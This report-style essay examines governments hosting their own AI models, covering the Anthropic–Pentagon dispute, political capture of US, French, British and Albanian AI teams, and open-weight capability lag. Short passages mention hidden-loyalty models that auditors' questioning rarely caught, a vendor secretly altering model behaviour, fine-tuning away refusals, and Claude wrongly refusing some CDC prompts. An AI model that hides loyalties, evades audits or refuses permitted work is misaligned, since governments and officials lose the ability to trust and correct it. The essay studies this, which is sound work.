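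An instruction would be much harder to keep secret among a thousand caseworkers than among three administrators. If each person who knew of it had an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that all thousand caseworkers kept quiet would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. For the three administrators, it would be 97%. The first figure exaggerates the protection a large workforce offers, because people don't decide independently and fear or loyalty can silence a whole office. But the gap is so large that even a much less outspoken workforce would be a stronger check than three administrators. Political control of such small teams matters because their members might also have strong reasons to obey.

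A large workforce doesn't always stop a bad policy. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used averaged annual income to claim unlawful debts from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would need new legislation, and staff raised objections, yet the scheme ran for years. The warnings left documents that a royal commission later used to establish who had known what. But a change to a search threshold might never produce a warning, because only the person making it would know there was anything to object to.

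Caseworkers can still overrule the assistant, and DINUM's guide tells them not to give AI a task they couldn't do themselves. An experienced caseworker would probably remember the circular and correct the answer, but a new recruit who had learned the rules from the assistant wouldn't know about it. This check could therefore weaken as experienced staff retire.

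## What is lost when no outside company can refuse

When officials can no longer tell that an assistant's answer is wrong, the company that made the model might still object to how the government uses it, but it loses most of its means of objecting if the government runs the weights itself. A 2026 dispute in the United States gave the best evidence so far of how effective those means are. It began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in two ways.

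### How a vendor can limit a government

Suppose an interior ministry wants a model to read social media and build a file on everyone who organises protests. The company supplying the model could insist on a contract term that forbids this, or rely on its usage policy, a standard list of forbidden uses that customers accept. It could train the model to refuse such requests or, if they pass through its servers, monitor them and block some. As a last resort, it could withdraw the model.

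Contract terms and usage policies work only if the ministry follows them or the vendor finds out that it hasn't. A trained refusal works even when nobody is monitoring how the model is used, but it can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the incident and gives an unusually detailed account of Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national-security customers.

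Claude Gov is close to the licensed arrangement described earlier, in which a company supplies proprietary weights but doesn't run them. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that monitoring software gives each one, and the software can't block anything.

| Means | Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems | Downloaded open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Binding, but Anthropic can't see whether the Pentagon keeps to them | None beyond the licence |
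| Usage policy | Binding as part of the contract, with no technical enforcement | Whatever the developer attaches to the licence, with nobody checking |
| Trained refusals | Part of the model that Anthropic delivers | Last until the government retrains the model |
| Monitoring | Scores that Anthropic can't read | None by the developer |
| Withdrawal | Anthropic can refuse to supply new models, but can't shut down a deployed copy | The developer can only stop publishing new models |

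Anthropic had therefore given up most of its technical control before the dispute began. The Pentagon was objecting to a promise it had made.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, in talks about a new platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

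The Pentagon's answer was mainly about who should decide. Its spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But it would not give a supplier a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, an officer might have had to phone a company during an operation. This is the government's strongest point, although the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy.

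On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

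Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Officials who had no part in the dispute lost a tool because their own president ordered its removal, and self-hosting would not have protected them from such an order.

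### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic under two laws, and the challenges went to different courts. One law, section 3252 of the federal code on the armed forces, concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Michael's four-page memorandum argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation.

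Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this on 27 August. By then, neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new one before approving it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The evidence included an email sent on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, in which Michael told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a contract.

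The government's fallback argument, that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it, was better. Lin noted that the record did not explain why testing would miss such a change. Lamerton and Roger's experiments, described earlier, show that testing could miss it, because auditors who only questioned the models rarely found a concealed loyalty. But the same worry applies to every other vendor's models and to downloaded open weights, so it doesn't justify singling out Anthropic.

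The Justice Department also narrowed the section 3252 designation. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department said that contractors could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for the Pentagon's national security systems. This is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because code would be one of the easiest places for a disloyal model to do harm.

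The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement in wartime. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that Hegseth had stayed within the 2018 act and the Constitution because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job, according to the Clearinghouse.

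The rulings conflict in their reasoning, but both can stand because they concern different laws. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) explains that Lin's judgment cancelled one designation and left the other in force. Lin also ruled against most of the civilian agencies that had dropped Claude, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own vendors.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now,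 a company that attaches conditions to its sales to the Pentagon risks exclusion, a point Anthropic made in its petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

### Open weights as a way round the vendor

In March 2026, before any of these rulings, Grogan argued in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights would end such disputes. Grogan thinks the Pentagon objected much more to Anthropic's discretion than to the limits themselves. The main evidence is that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on 28 February, with limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that Grogan considers the same in substance as Anthropic's. A government that holds the weights doesn't depend on any vendor's discretion. In August 2025, OpenAI had released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which an agency could run on an isolated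 classified network with "no OpenAI relationship and no usage policy to negotiate".

That last claim is true in practice, though slightly wrong formally. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence with a very short usage policy that requires users to comply with applicable law. Anyone who downloads the models therefore gets roughly the "all lawful uses" term that Anthropic refused to sign. The refusals trained into gpt-oss aren't much of an obstacle either. To learn what an attacker could do, OpenAI fine-tuned versions that no longer refused requests in sensitive fields, and it then released gpt-oss anyway.

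Some of Grogan's other claims don't match the court records:

- Grogan cites section 1323 of the federal procurement code as the second legal basis for the designation. Anthropic's challenge concerned section 4713.
- Grogan writes that a leaked memo by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised tensions in the days before the president's order. Amodei reportedly sent the memo on the day of the order, and the article that published it is dated 4 March, after the formal designation.
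- Grogan treats Anthropic as a vendor that could modify or withdraw a service in use. On the Pentagon's systems it could do neither.

The last error matters most because it exaggerates what open weights would have changed. The Pentagon already had copies of Anthropic's model that the company couldn't interfere with. Using gpt-oss would have freed the Pentagon from the contract and let it retrain the model, but it would still have needed a supplier for the next model.

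The OpenAI agreement is also awkward for Grogan's argument. If the Pentagon accepted the same limits from a competitor a day later, that fits Lin's finding of retaliation at least as well as it fits a principled objection to vendor discretion. Whether the limits were equivalent is disputed, since Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo. The Pentagon also signed a contract with limits even though gpt-oss had been available for more than six months, presumably because it wanted better models than the ones it could download.

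A government may not need a better model for less demanding work. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had already used Meta's Llama on federal employees' emails.

### Should a government need a company's permission?

The democratic case against vendor limits is strong because voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. The objection also applies to civilian work, where a vendor with bad motives could forbid a competition authority to use its model to investigate the vendor's own industry.

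Grogan compares AI companies to electric utilities, which can't cut off a defence contractor just because they dislike what it makes. The comparison is weak, because a utility usually has a local monopoly and a legal duty to serve. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and a buyer with alternatives can still act when one company refuses to sell.

"Lawful" is also a lower standard than it sounds. American agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers that they might otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and AI makes it much cheaper to combine such data into profiles of millions of people. Forethought wants Congress to close this loophole, and Congress is the right body to do it. Until it acts, however, a vendor's contract may be the only rule against the practice.

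### A refusal from outside

The case for vendor limits gets stronger as AI takes over officials' work. Forethought cites South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something much worse. Replacing officials with a model removes that check, and a government that holds the weights can train away the model's own refusals. The vendor might then be one of the few parties still able to refuse.

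But vendors are badly placed to do this. As Forethought notes, government contracts often forbid them to keep any data, so they may never learn what their model is doing. Even asking can hurt a vendor. In his memorandum, Michael held it against Anthropic that its leadership had questioned a use of Claude in a military operation. The questioning turned out to be a comment one executive made to another Pentagon supplier, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

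Vendors also depend on the government's favour. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. The government can also restrict exports of its models, as it did in June. Most companies would give in sooner, and a less scrupulous one might drop its limits to win a contract.

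A vendor's refusal is a weak barrier, since the government can usually find another supplier. It is useful mainly because it can make a demand public. The Pentagon had to ask Anthropic for wider permission, and the resulting quarrel put the request in the newspapers, produced a court record and, according to Forethought, brought military AI and surveillance to the attention of Congress. If the Pentagon had been using an equally good downloaded model, it would not have had to ask anyone, and the public might never have heard about the issue. When a government hosts its own model, an auditor outside the executive, or someone similar, needs the right to find out how it is used.

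Even a determined vendor would not have caught the change to the housing-benefit assistant described earlier. No usage policy forbids a ministry from removing a circular from its own document search, and a vendor that can't see the prompts would have no reason to suspect the removal.

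## Political capture of in-house AI teams

Only a few people in a ministry could remove a circular from the documents its AI assistant searches, and a government can replace those people. It can also change what the technical team is willing to do by appointing a new head, changing the reporting line or cutting the budget, without changing the model.

An in-house AI team is captured when someone uses appointments, dismissals, reporting lines, budgets or access rights to change whom it serves. Most political changes to a team aren't capture, because elected politicians are supposed to direct the civil service. For example, a housing minister may appoint a new head, cancel a failing project and order the team to build an AI assistant that applies a stricter income rule from a new law, and the team still serves the ministry and the law. But if the minister appoints a party loyalist who has the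 assistant leave out a rule that is still in force, the team is serving the minister instead.

Both ministers use the same lawful power of appointment, so a more useful test than legality is how each minister chose the new people and whether outsiders can still see what the team does. Suppliers can also capture a team, with bribes or promises of jobs, and engineers who quietly ignore lawful instructions from a government they dislike have captured it for themselves.

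### From the US Digital Service to DOGE

The Obama administration created the US Digital Service in 2014, inside the White House budget office, to bring technologists into government for short periods. On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service, after the "Department of Government Efficiency", a cost-cutting campaign led by Elon Musk. His order, *Establishing and Implementing the President’s “Department of Government Efficiency”* (Federal Register, 2025), made the head of the service report to the White House chief of staff. It required every agency to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically including an engineer, a lawyer and a personnel specialist, and to give the service full access to the agency's unclassified records and computer systems.

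The president could move the service out of the budget office with one signature because the service had no basis in statute, as its acting head told a court. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, cites that statement and describes the move. A president would usually need Congress to change the law before doing the same to a unit created by statute.

The new leadership then re-interviewed the existing staff. Dozens lost their jobs in February, and 21 others resigned together later that month, according to Nextgov/FCW's *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE* (2025). They wrote in their resignation letter that several interviewers refused to identify themselves and asked about political loyalty. According to CBS News' *21 DOGE staffers, whose employment predated Musk agency, resign*, the signatories withheld their names, so the public can't check which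 staffer heard what.

The White House's own statement is stronger evidence. Its deputy press secretary, Harrison Fields, told Nextgov/FCW that "career bureaucrats who don't align with the President or DOGE" were not welcome. The service is part of the president's executive office, where presidents routinely choose supporters. But it had been a team of engineers who repaired public websites, and it now had access to nearly every agency. Of the American cases, this one best fits the definition of capture.

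Outsiders found the new service hard to inspect. GAO identified 206 people who had worked on DOGE from within the president's executive office, but that office provided none of the ethics training records and financial disclosures GAO requested for them. Ten of the 25 agencies GAO approached had not supplied what it requested by late July 2026. Officials have also told courts that the service keeps its records under the Presidential Records Act, which leaves their management to the sitting president. If such a unit ran an AI assistant, its system prompts would presumably fall under the same rule.

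DOGE did not last long as an organisation. In November 2025 the government's personnel chief, Scott Kupor, said it no longer had centralised leadership, though its principles were "alive and well" (Defense One, 2025). The temporary organisation inside the service expired on 4 July 2026, but the service itself has no end date. The service reported having 230 people in August 2024, and the administration counted 49 full-time equivalents for fiscal year 2025. Full-time equivalents measure hours worked, so headcount may have fallen by less.

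The history of the US Digital Service is a warning to any government whose AI team was set up by executive order. The service did not run a language model for civil servants, so its history is evidence about digital units rather than AI.

### The closure of 18F

18F was a technology consultancy of about 90 people inside the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that manages federal buildings, purchasing and shared technology. At one in the morning on 1 March 2025, Thomas Shedd, who ran GSA's technology unit, told the staff by email that 18F was "non-critical" and that GSA was eliminating it. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) quotes the email, in which Shedd attributed the decision to "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership" in the administration and GSA. To justify it, he cited the president's orders to cut staff and a GSA memo against non-essential consulting.

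That explanation is plausible, because the administration was cutting consultants and staff everywhere. But weeks earlier Musk had written that 18F was "deleted" when he reposted a message calling it a "far left government computer office". About 80 former employees appealed in May 2025. According to FedScoop, they argue that the government chose them for dismissal in retaliation for their perceived politics. Newsday reported that Trump had recently fired the chairwoman of the board that hears such appeals. In a March 2026 statement, the former staff still maintained that their dismissals were illegal (18F, 2026).

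Law360's *Trump Signs Order Stripping 'Policy' Employee Protections* reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an order removing job protections from certain federal employees in policy roles. In October a federal judge, Jesse Furman, rejected the administration's argument that the president's constitutional powers let him fire officials regardless of civil service law (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). A president may set an in-house AI team's priorities but, on Furman's reading, can't ignore the rules on dismissing its members.

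Shedd also planned to halve the rest of GSA's technology unit. In remarks that FedScoop obtained, he said it would do only work that law or policy required, that met the administration's definition of critical, and that GSA's leaders had prioritised in line with the administration's priorities. Some of the remaining staff were helping to build a chatbot.

### GSAi

In early March 2025, WIRED reported that DOGE had given a chatbot called GSAi to about 1,500 GSA employees, after a pilot with 150 in February. WIRED's unnamed sources said that the tool had been in development for months and that DOGE had greatly accelerated its release (Fortune, 2025), but the story spread as one about Musk's chatbot.

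On 10 January 2025, before the change of president, GSA (2025) wrote that it was expanding a pilot of language-model tools for its staff. This supports the earlier origin of GSAi, although the post doesn't name it. The post quotes Zach Whitman, the agency's chief AI officer, who later presented GSAi to the public and was still in that role in autumn 2025. He stayed while DOGE removed people around him, which is some evidence against a takeover of the AI team itself.

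The chatbot used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 by default, but users could also choose Claude Sonnet 3.5 or Meta's Llama 3.2. An internal memo suggested using it to draft emails, prepare talking points, summarise text and write code, according to Engadget's *DOGE has reportedly started rolling out a custom chatbot*. WIRED also reported a plan to use it to analyse contracts and procurement data.

GSA announced the tool later that month and said staff had asked for a safer alternative to commercial chatbots. In FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers*, an agency official said that GSA would judge the tool by how many people used it, not by how many jobs it saved. The official also said that nobody was supposed to use it for official decisions and that the models had no access to GSA's internal documents. This official was anonymous too, so these reassuring details deserve as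 much caution as the alarming ones.

GSA logged employees' prompts but did not classify the conversations as federal records. The agency could therefore read what its staff asked, while outsiders had a weaker claim to see the same text. Neither the documents nor the anonymous reports show anyone changing GSAi's answers for political reasons.

### Models that read emails and contracts

The closest American case began in January 2025, when the government sent federal employees an email, "Fork in the Road", inviting them to leave by replying "resign". Mezha's *DOGE used Meta AI instead of Grok to analyze government officials' letters*, citing WIRED, reports that DOGE staff at the personnel office then analysed the replies with a downloaded copy of Llama 2, which they ran on local machines without sending the replies over the internet. Because the model ran locally, Meta could not see or stop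 this use.

The task may have been harmless. Sorting thousands of replies into resignations, refusals and questions is clerical work, and a model from 2023 could do much of it. But the same setup could identify the employees who had replied angrily, and only the people running it would know if it had.

The evidence for claims about later emails is weaker. After the administration asked employees to list five accomplishments each week, members of Congress wrote in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Beyer that DOGE had reportedly analysed the answers with AI. ITC.ua found no evidence that Llama 2 was used for this, though some employees suspected that DOGE had reused the code. In April, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said DOGE was using AI to look for anti-Trump sentiment in workers' communications, including at the Environmental Protection Agency. Fortune (2025) repeated the report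 and got no reply from DOGE. If the report is true, this would be a clear case of AI serving a president's political interests against the civil service, but no document has confirmed it.

The best documentary evidence about AI concerns its use in reviewing contracts. A presidential order required the Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care and benefits to former soldiers, to review all its contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer who spent nearly two months at DOGE, wrote a tool that used a language model to help with the review. ProPublica obtained the code and prompts and showed them to specialists, who found serious flaws, including the use of older general-purpose models unsuited to the work. Lavingia agreed there had been mistakes.

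A president can legitimately order a review of contracts, and the flaws seem to have come from haste rather than disloyalty. The case shows how a political instruction was turned into a prompt. An engineer had to tell the model which kinds of contract the department could do without, and the people affected had no chance to dispute that description before the model applied it.

### USAi

In August 2025 GSA opened USAi, a successor to GSAi, to all federal agencies. GSA presented it as part of the White House's AI Action Plan. By autumn it offered models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and GSA was working with more than 15 agencies, according to FedScoop's *GSA AI chief says USAi has become like ‘code development’ between agencies*. Bordoloi (2026) reports that more than 25 agencies used it by June 2026, with 16 more due to join by the end of the year. USAi's free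 trial has since ended, and GSA is preparing a paid service.

GSA has the most control over USAi. In GovCIO Media's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce*, officials described the agency as a "curator of sorts" that decides which models to offer. Its team also built in the system prompts and safety filters, according to GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*. Each agency can decide who uses which model and adjust settings through a console (FedTech, 2025).

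Model vendors can't see the prompts. Under GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, an agency's administrators can read its logs for a limited time before the system deletes them. They may use the logs for the agency's "own purposes", including audits by inspectors general and GAO. GSA supplied documents for GAO's investigation of DOGE, but many agencies did not, so auditors' access depends a good deal on the agency.

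On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA removed the company's models from USAi the same day and declared that it stood with the president. A month later a court suspended the order, and GSA restored the models (GSA, 2026). This is the clearest documented case of a president changing which models a government platform offers, and it happened publicly. The change affected which supplier's models were available, but there is no sign that it altered the instructions given to the remaining models.

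Anthropic could go to court because the order cost it business. If the president had told GSA to retrain a downloaded copy of Llama, no company would have lost a contract, and an official who got different answers from the model would have struggled to prove harm.

The platform's reporting lines have also moved closer to the White House. GSA's *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services* announced that the federal chief information officer would also run GSA's technology unit, part of which builds USAi. As chief information officer, Barbaccia works in the budget office, which wrote the neutrality rules for purchased models. Having him in both jobs may make coordination easier, but it leaves less separation between the people who define bias and those who configure the platform.

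A neighbouring team at GSA changed more abruptly in September 2026. The agency replaced the head of the US Web Design System, which supplies shared components for federal websites, with an AI engineer from the Treasury (Robles, 2026, *GSA’s web design system head replaced with Treasury AI engineer*). Dozens of software developers protested in a letter after the new leadership brought in AI tools and shut out members of the project's open-source community, according to FedScoop's *Websites ‘in jeopardy’ amid U.S. Web Design System takeover, coalition tells GSA* (2026). An AI project with public code could lose the outsiders who read its code in the same way.

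### France, Britain and Albania

France's DINUM, which runs the Assistant, is also close to political power. Its director, Stéphanie Schaer, told the Assemblée nationale that DINUM is a service of the prime minister, under the joint authority of the prime minister and the minister for public accounts. The president appoints directors of this rank in the Council of Ministers, and the government can remove them at any time. DINUM's 250 staff are harder to remove. Career officials have statutory protection, although fixed-term contracts can expire.

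DINUM also reviews the ministries' large digital projects, which can't start without its approval. It issues about 20 opinions a year and publishes them. The review threshold recently rose from €9 million to €15 million, with a separate threshold of €2 million a year for software that ministries rent as an online service. DINUM's AI commitments for 2023 to 2025 totalled €8.7 million, so a project of that size would fall below the main threshold.

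The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, asked how DINUM could judge a project from one of the ministries above it. His example was the finance ministry's approach to the American company Palantir about software for its financial intelligence unit. Schaer replied that classified systems like this one are outside DINUM's remit, but that DINUM checks the ministries' other projects against the state's rules on digital purchasing and cloud services. DINUM therefore has the formal power to block an unclassified project, even from a ministry above it, but its director may hesitate to use that power because the government can remove the director at any time.

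In spring 2026 the prime minister announced that DINUM would merge with DITP, the directorate for public-sector reform, to form one authority for digital affairs and AI. The announcement followed a cyberattack on the agency that issues identity documents, which exposed the data of nearly 12 million people. By early May the plan had changed, and DITP would stay separate and take over part of DINUM's staff, according to an Acteurs publics report that Ministère de l’Économie's *Administration électronique & Données publiques* (2026) summarises. In mid-May the government confirmed that it would create a State Digital and Artificial Intelligence Authority, as Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026) reports.

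DITP wrote the official evaluation of the Assistant's trial, so keeping it separate avoids putting the builders and their evaluator under the same head, as a full merger would have done. The public debate seems to have missed this advantage. The new body's independence is less certain. Calling it an "authority" doesn't protect it from ministers, because in France only a statute can create an independent administrative authority.

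Like the American changes, the French ones altered reporting lines and transferred staff, but a security failure prompted them, and no public evidence suggests that anyone tested staff for loyalty. The risk of political capture will be greater after the 2027 presidential election, when a new government could choose a new head for the team that writes the Assistant's system prompt.

Ministers have less say over appointments at Britain's Incubator for AI, which built Redbox. The Conservative government set it up in the Cabinet Office in late 2023, and Labour moved it to DSIT, the science and technology department, after the 2024 election. A minister can set the Incubator's priorities or close it, but can't simply install a party worker as its permanent head, because the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to recruit civil servants on merit through fair and open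 competition, with limited exceptions. The Incubator publishes much of its code, though outsiders can't see every setting of the running tools.

Albania's case concerns money more than party politics. AKSHI, the national agency for the information society, answers to the prime minister and built Diella, an AI assistant, with Microsoft. Prime Minister Edi Rama, who promoted Diella as a cure for corruption, presented it in September 2025 as a "minister" responsible for public procurement. That December, anti-corruption prosecutors had AKSHI's director and deputy director placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The suspicions were about the agency's contracts, not Diella's answers. If the suspicions prove true, they would show that business interests had captured the agency.

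| Unit | Who appoints the head | Who can dismiss staff | Who can change the model | Who outside can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US DOGE Service | The White House | The White House | It runs no known general assistant | GAO and the courts, with little cooperation |
| GSA's USAi team | GSA's leaders, who answer to the president | GSA, within civil service law | GSA, agencies for their own settings, and the president by directive | Inspectors general, GAO and the courts |
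| DINUM | The president, in the Council of Ministers | The government for the director; civil service rules and contracts protect the rest | DINUM, probably with Mistral's consent for changes to the weights | Parliament, the state auditors and the data protection authority |
| Incubator for AI | DSIT, through open competition | DSIT, under civil service rules and employment law | The Incubator or the department that runs the tool | Parliament, the National Audit Office and readers of the published code |
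| AKSHI | The prime minister | The agency's head, under the prime minister | AKSHI and its suppliers | State auditors and anti-corruption prosecutors |

AKSHI's formal structure looks like the weakest of the five, but prosecutors who don't answer to the prime minister could still investigate its leaders by examining contracts and bids. An investigator who suspected political capture of a model would need copies of the whole system from before and after a change of leadership, but none of these governments is known to have given an outsider such copies. So the lack of a proven case of politicians rewriting a general assistant's answers is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

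## Whether control costs competence

A government that runs its own model can choose only from those it can obtain and host, which rarely include the very best. Its capability lag is the time by which its model trails the best available elsewhere. In late 2026, a government that accepted Chinese models and installed them at once could have kept the lag to about three months, while a more cautious one could easily have been a year behind. A year's lag hardly matters for an ordinary letter but matters much more for long technical work, and it can weaken the government's control if officials abandon the official tool and go back to ChatGPT.

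### Three delays that add up

Open-weight models trail closed ones, which developers offer only through online services. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Raschka counted the days since a public closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. This lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

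Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the leading open model, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed ones and found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, or accidentally train them on web pages that contain the answers, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle a ministry's files.

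The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4o when it came out in July 2024, 71 days after GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, using different tests, credits DeepSeek V3 with matching GPT-4o that December, seven months after GPT-4o's release. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave the open model Kimi K2.6 a score of about 152 in April 2026, with a range from 148 to 159. GPT-5 had passed the bottom of that range eight months earlier, while the top was higher than the score of GPT-5.4 Pro, then one of the best closed models. Errors in different models' scores probably move together, so the lag is less uncertain than this range suggests, but a figure like 93 days is still only a rough estimate.

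Insisting on a domestic model adds a second delay. There appears to be no comparable public figure for Mistral's Large 4, the model France could download, but it must trail Kimi on Raschka's index, since Kimi led all open models in December. Excluding only Chinese models adds 84 days by the same measure, the difference between Ergo's lag and Kimi's.

Size can force a similar choice. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights. Even compressed to four bits each, the weights would take up 1.5 terabytes, so a single copy would need more than 30 chips with 48 gigabytes of memory each. A ministry without that much hardware has to use a smaller model, whichever country the model comes from.

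Governments add a further delay because they need time to buy, approve and install a model. France's agreement with Mistral set Medium 3 as the minimum version for a trial that opened in December 2025. Mistral had released Medium 3 that May, so if the trial began with that version, the model was already seven months old. Llama 2 was 18 months old when DOGE staff ran it in early 2025.

Testing a new model for slant and hidden behaviour before a ministry installs it is worth some delay. But a government that rejected Chinese models and then spent six months testing and installing Ergo would be about a year behind by the time its officials could use it.

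### What a lag costs in feasible tasks

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, gives models tasks that people have also attempted. It uses the results to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

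If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model that is L months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of

$$2^{L/3.6}$$

| Lag | How a government might end up there | Factor | Horizon if the best model's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Best open model, installed at once | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 months | Best American open model, installed at once | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | The same American model, installed after six months | 10 | 2.7 hours |

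The calculation assumes that growth was steady throughout the period and that a model three months behind on a general index is also three months behind on METR's tasks. It also assumes that a ministry's work resembles those tasks, which mostly involve software.

The growth rate is fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. That would put the factor for a 12-month lag between about 8 and 13. The horizons in hours are much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But such an error would affect both models' horizons, so their ratio would stay roughly the same.

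The weakest assumption is that benchmark tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models managed in the company's own work, and 41 times as long as those Google's models managed at Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend. If models improve more slowly at ordinary work than at METR's tasks, a model that is a year behind trails by less than a factor of ten.

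A tenfold drop in a model's time horizon doesn't always mean the same loss of competence. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A drop from five hours to 30 minutes is therefore a far bigger loss than a drop from 30 minutes to three minutes.

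Much everyday administrative writing falls in the easy range. In the French trial, officials without AI took 21 minutes to answer an email chain and 33 minutes to summarise a six-page document. A model with a 2.7-hour horizon should usually manage work of that length, if the comparison with software tasks holds at all.

### What the French trial measured

DITP's official evaluation of France's Assistant is the best public evidence on how officials judged a government-run tool, but it can't show how much better they would have done with a stronger model.

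DITP surveyed testers in two ministries. In the finance ministry, 1,359 testers answered the opening questionnaire in December 2025, 874 in March and 465 in June. Another 221 officials who had not tried the tool answered a separate questionnaire in May. Justice ministry testers also received an opening questionnaire and a later one, which got 700 responses in January. DITP also interviewed about 20 testers and ran three focus groups with 33 participants.

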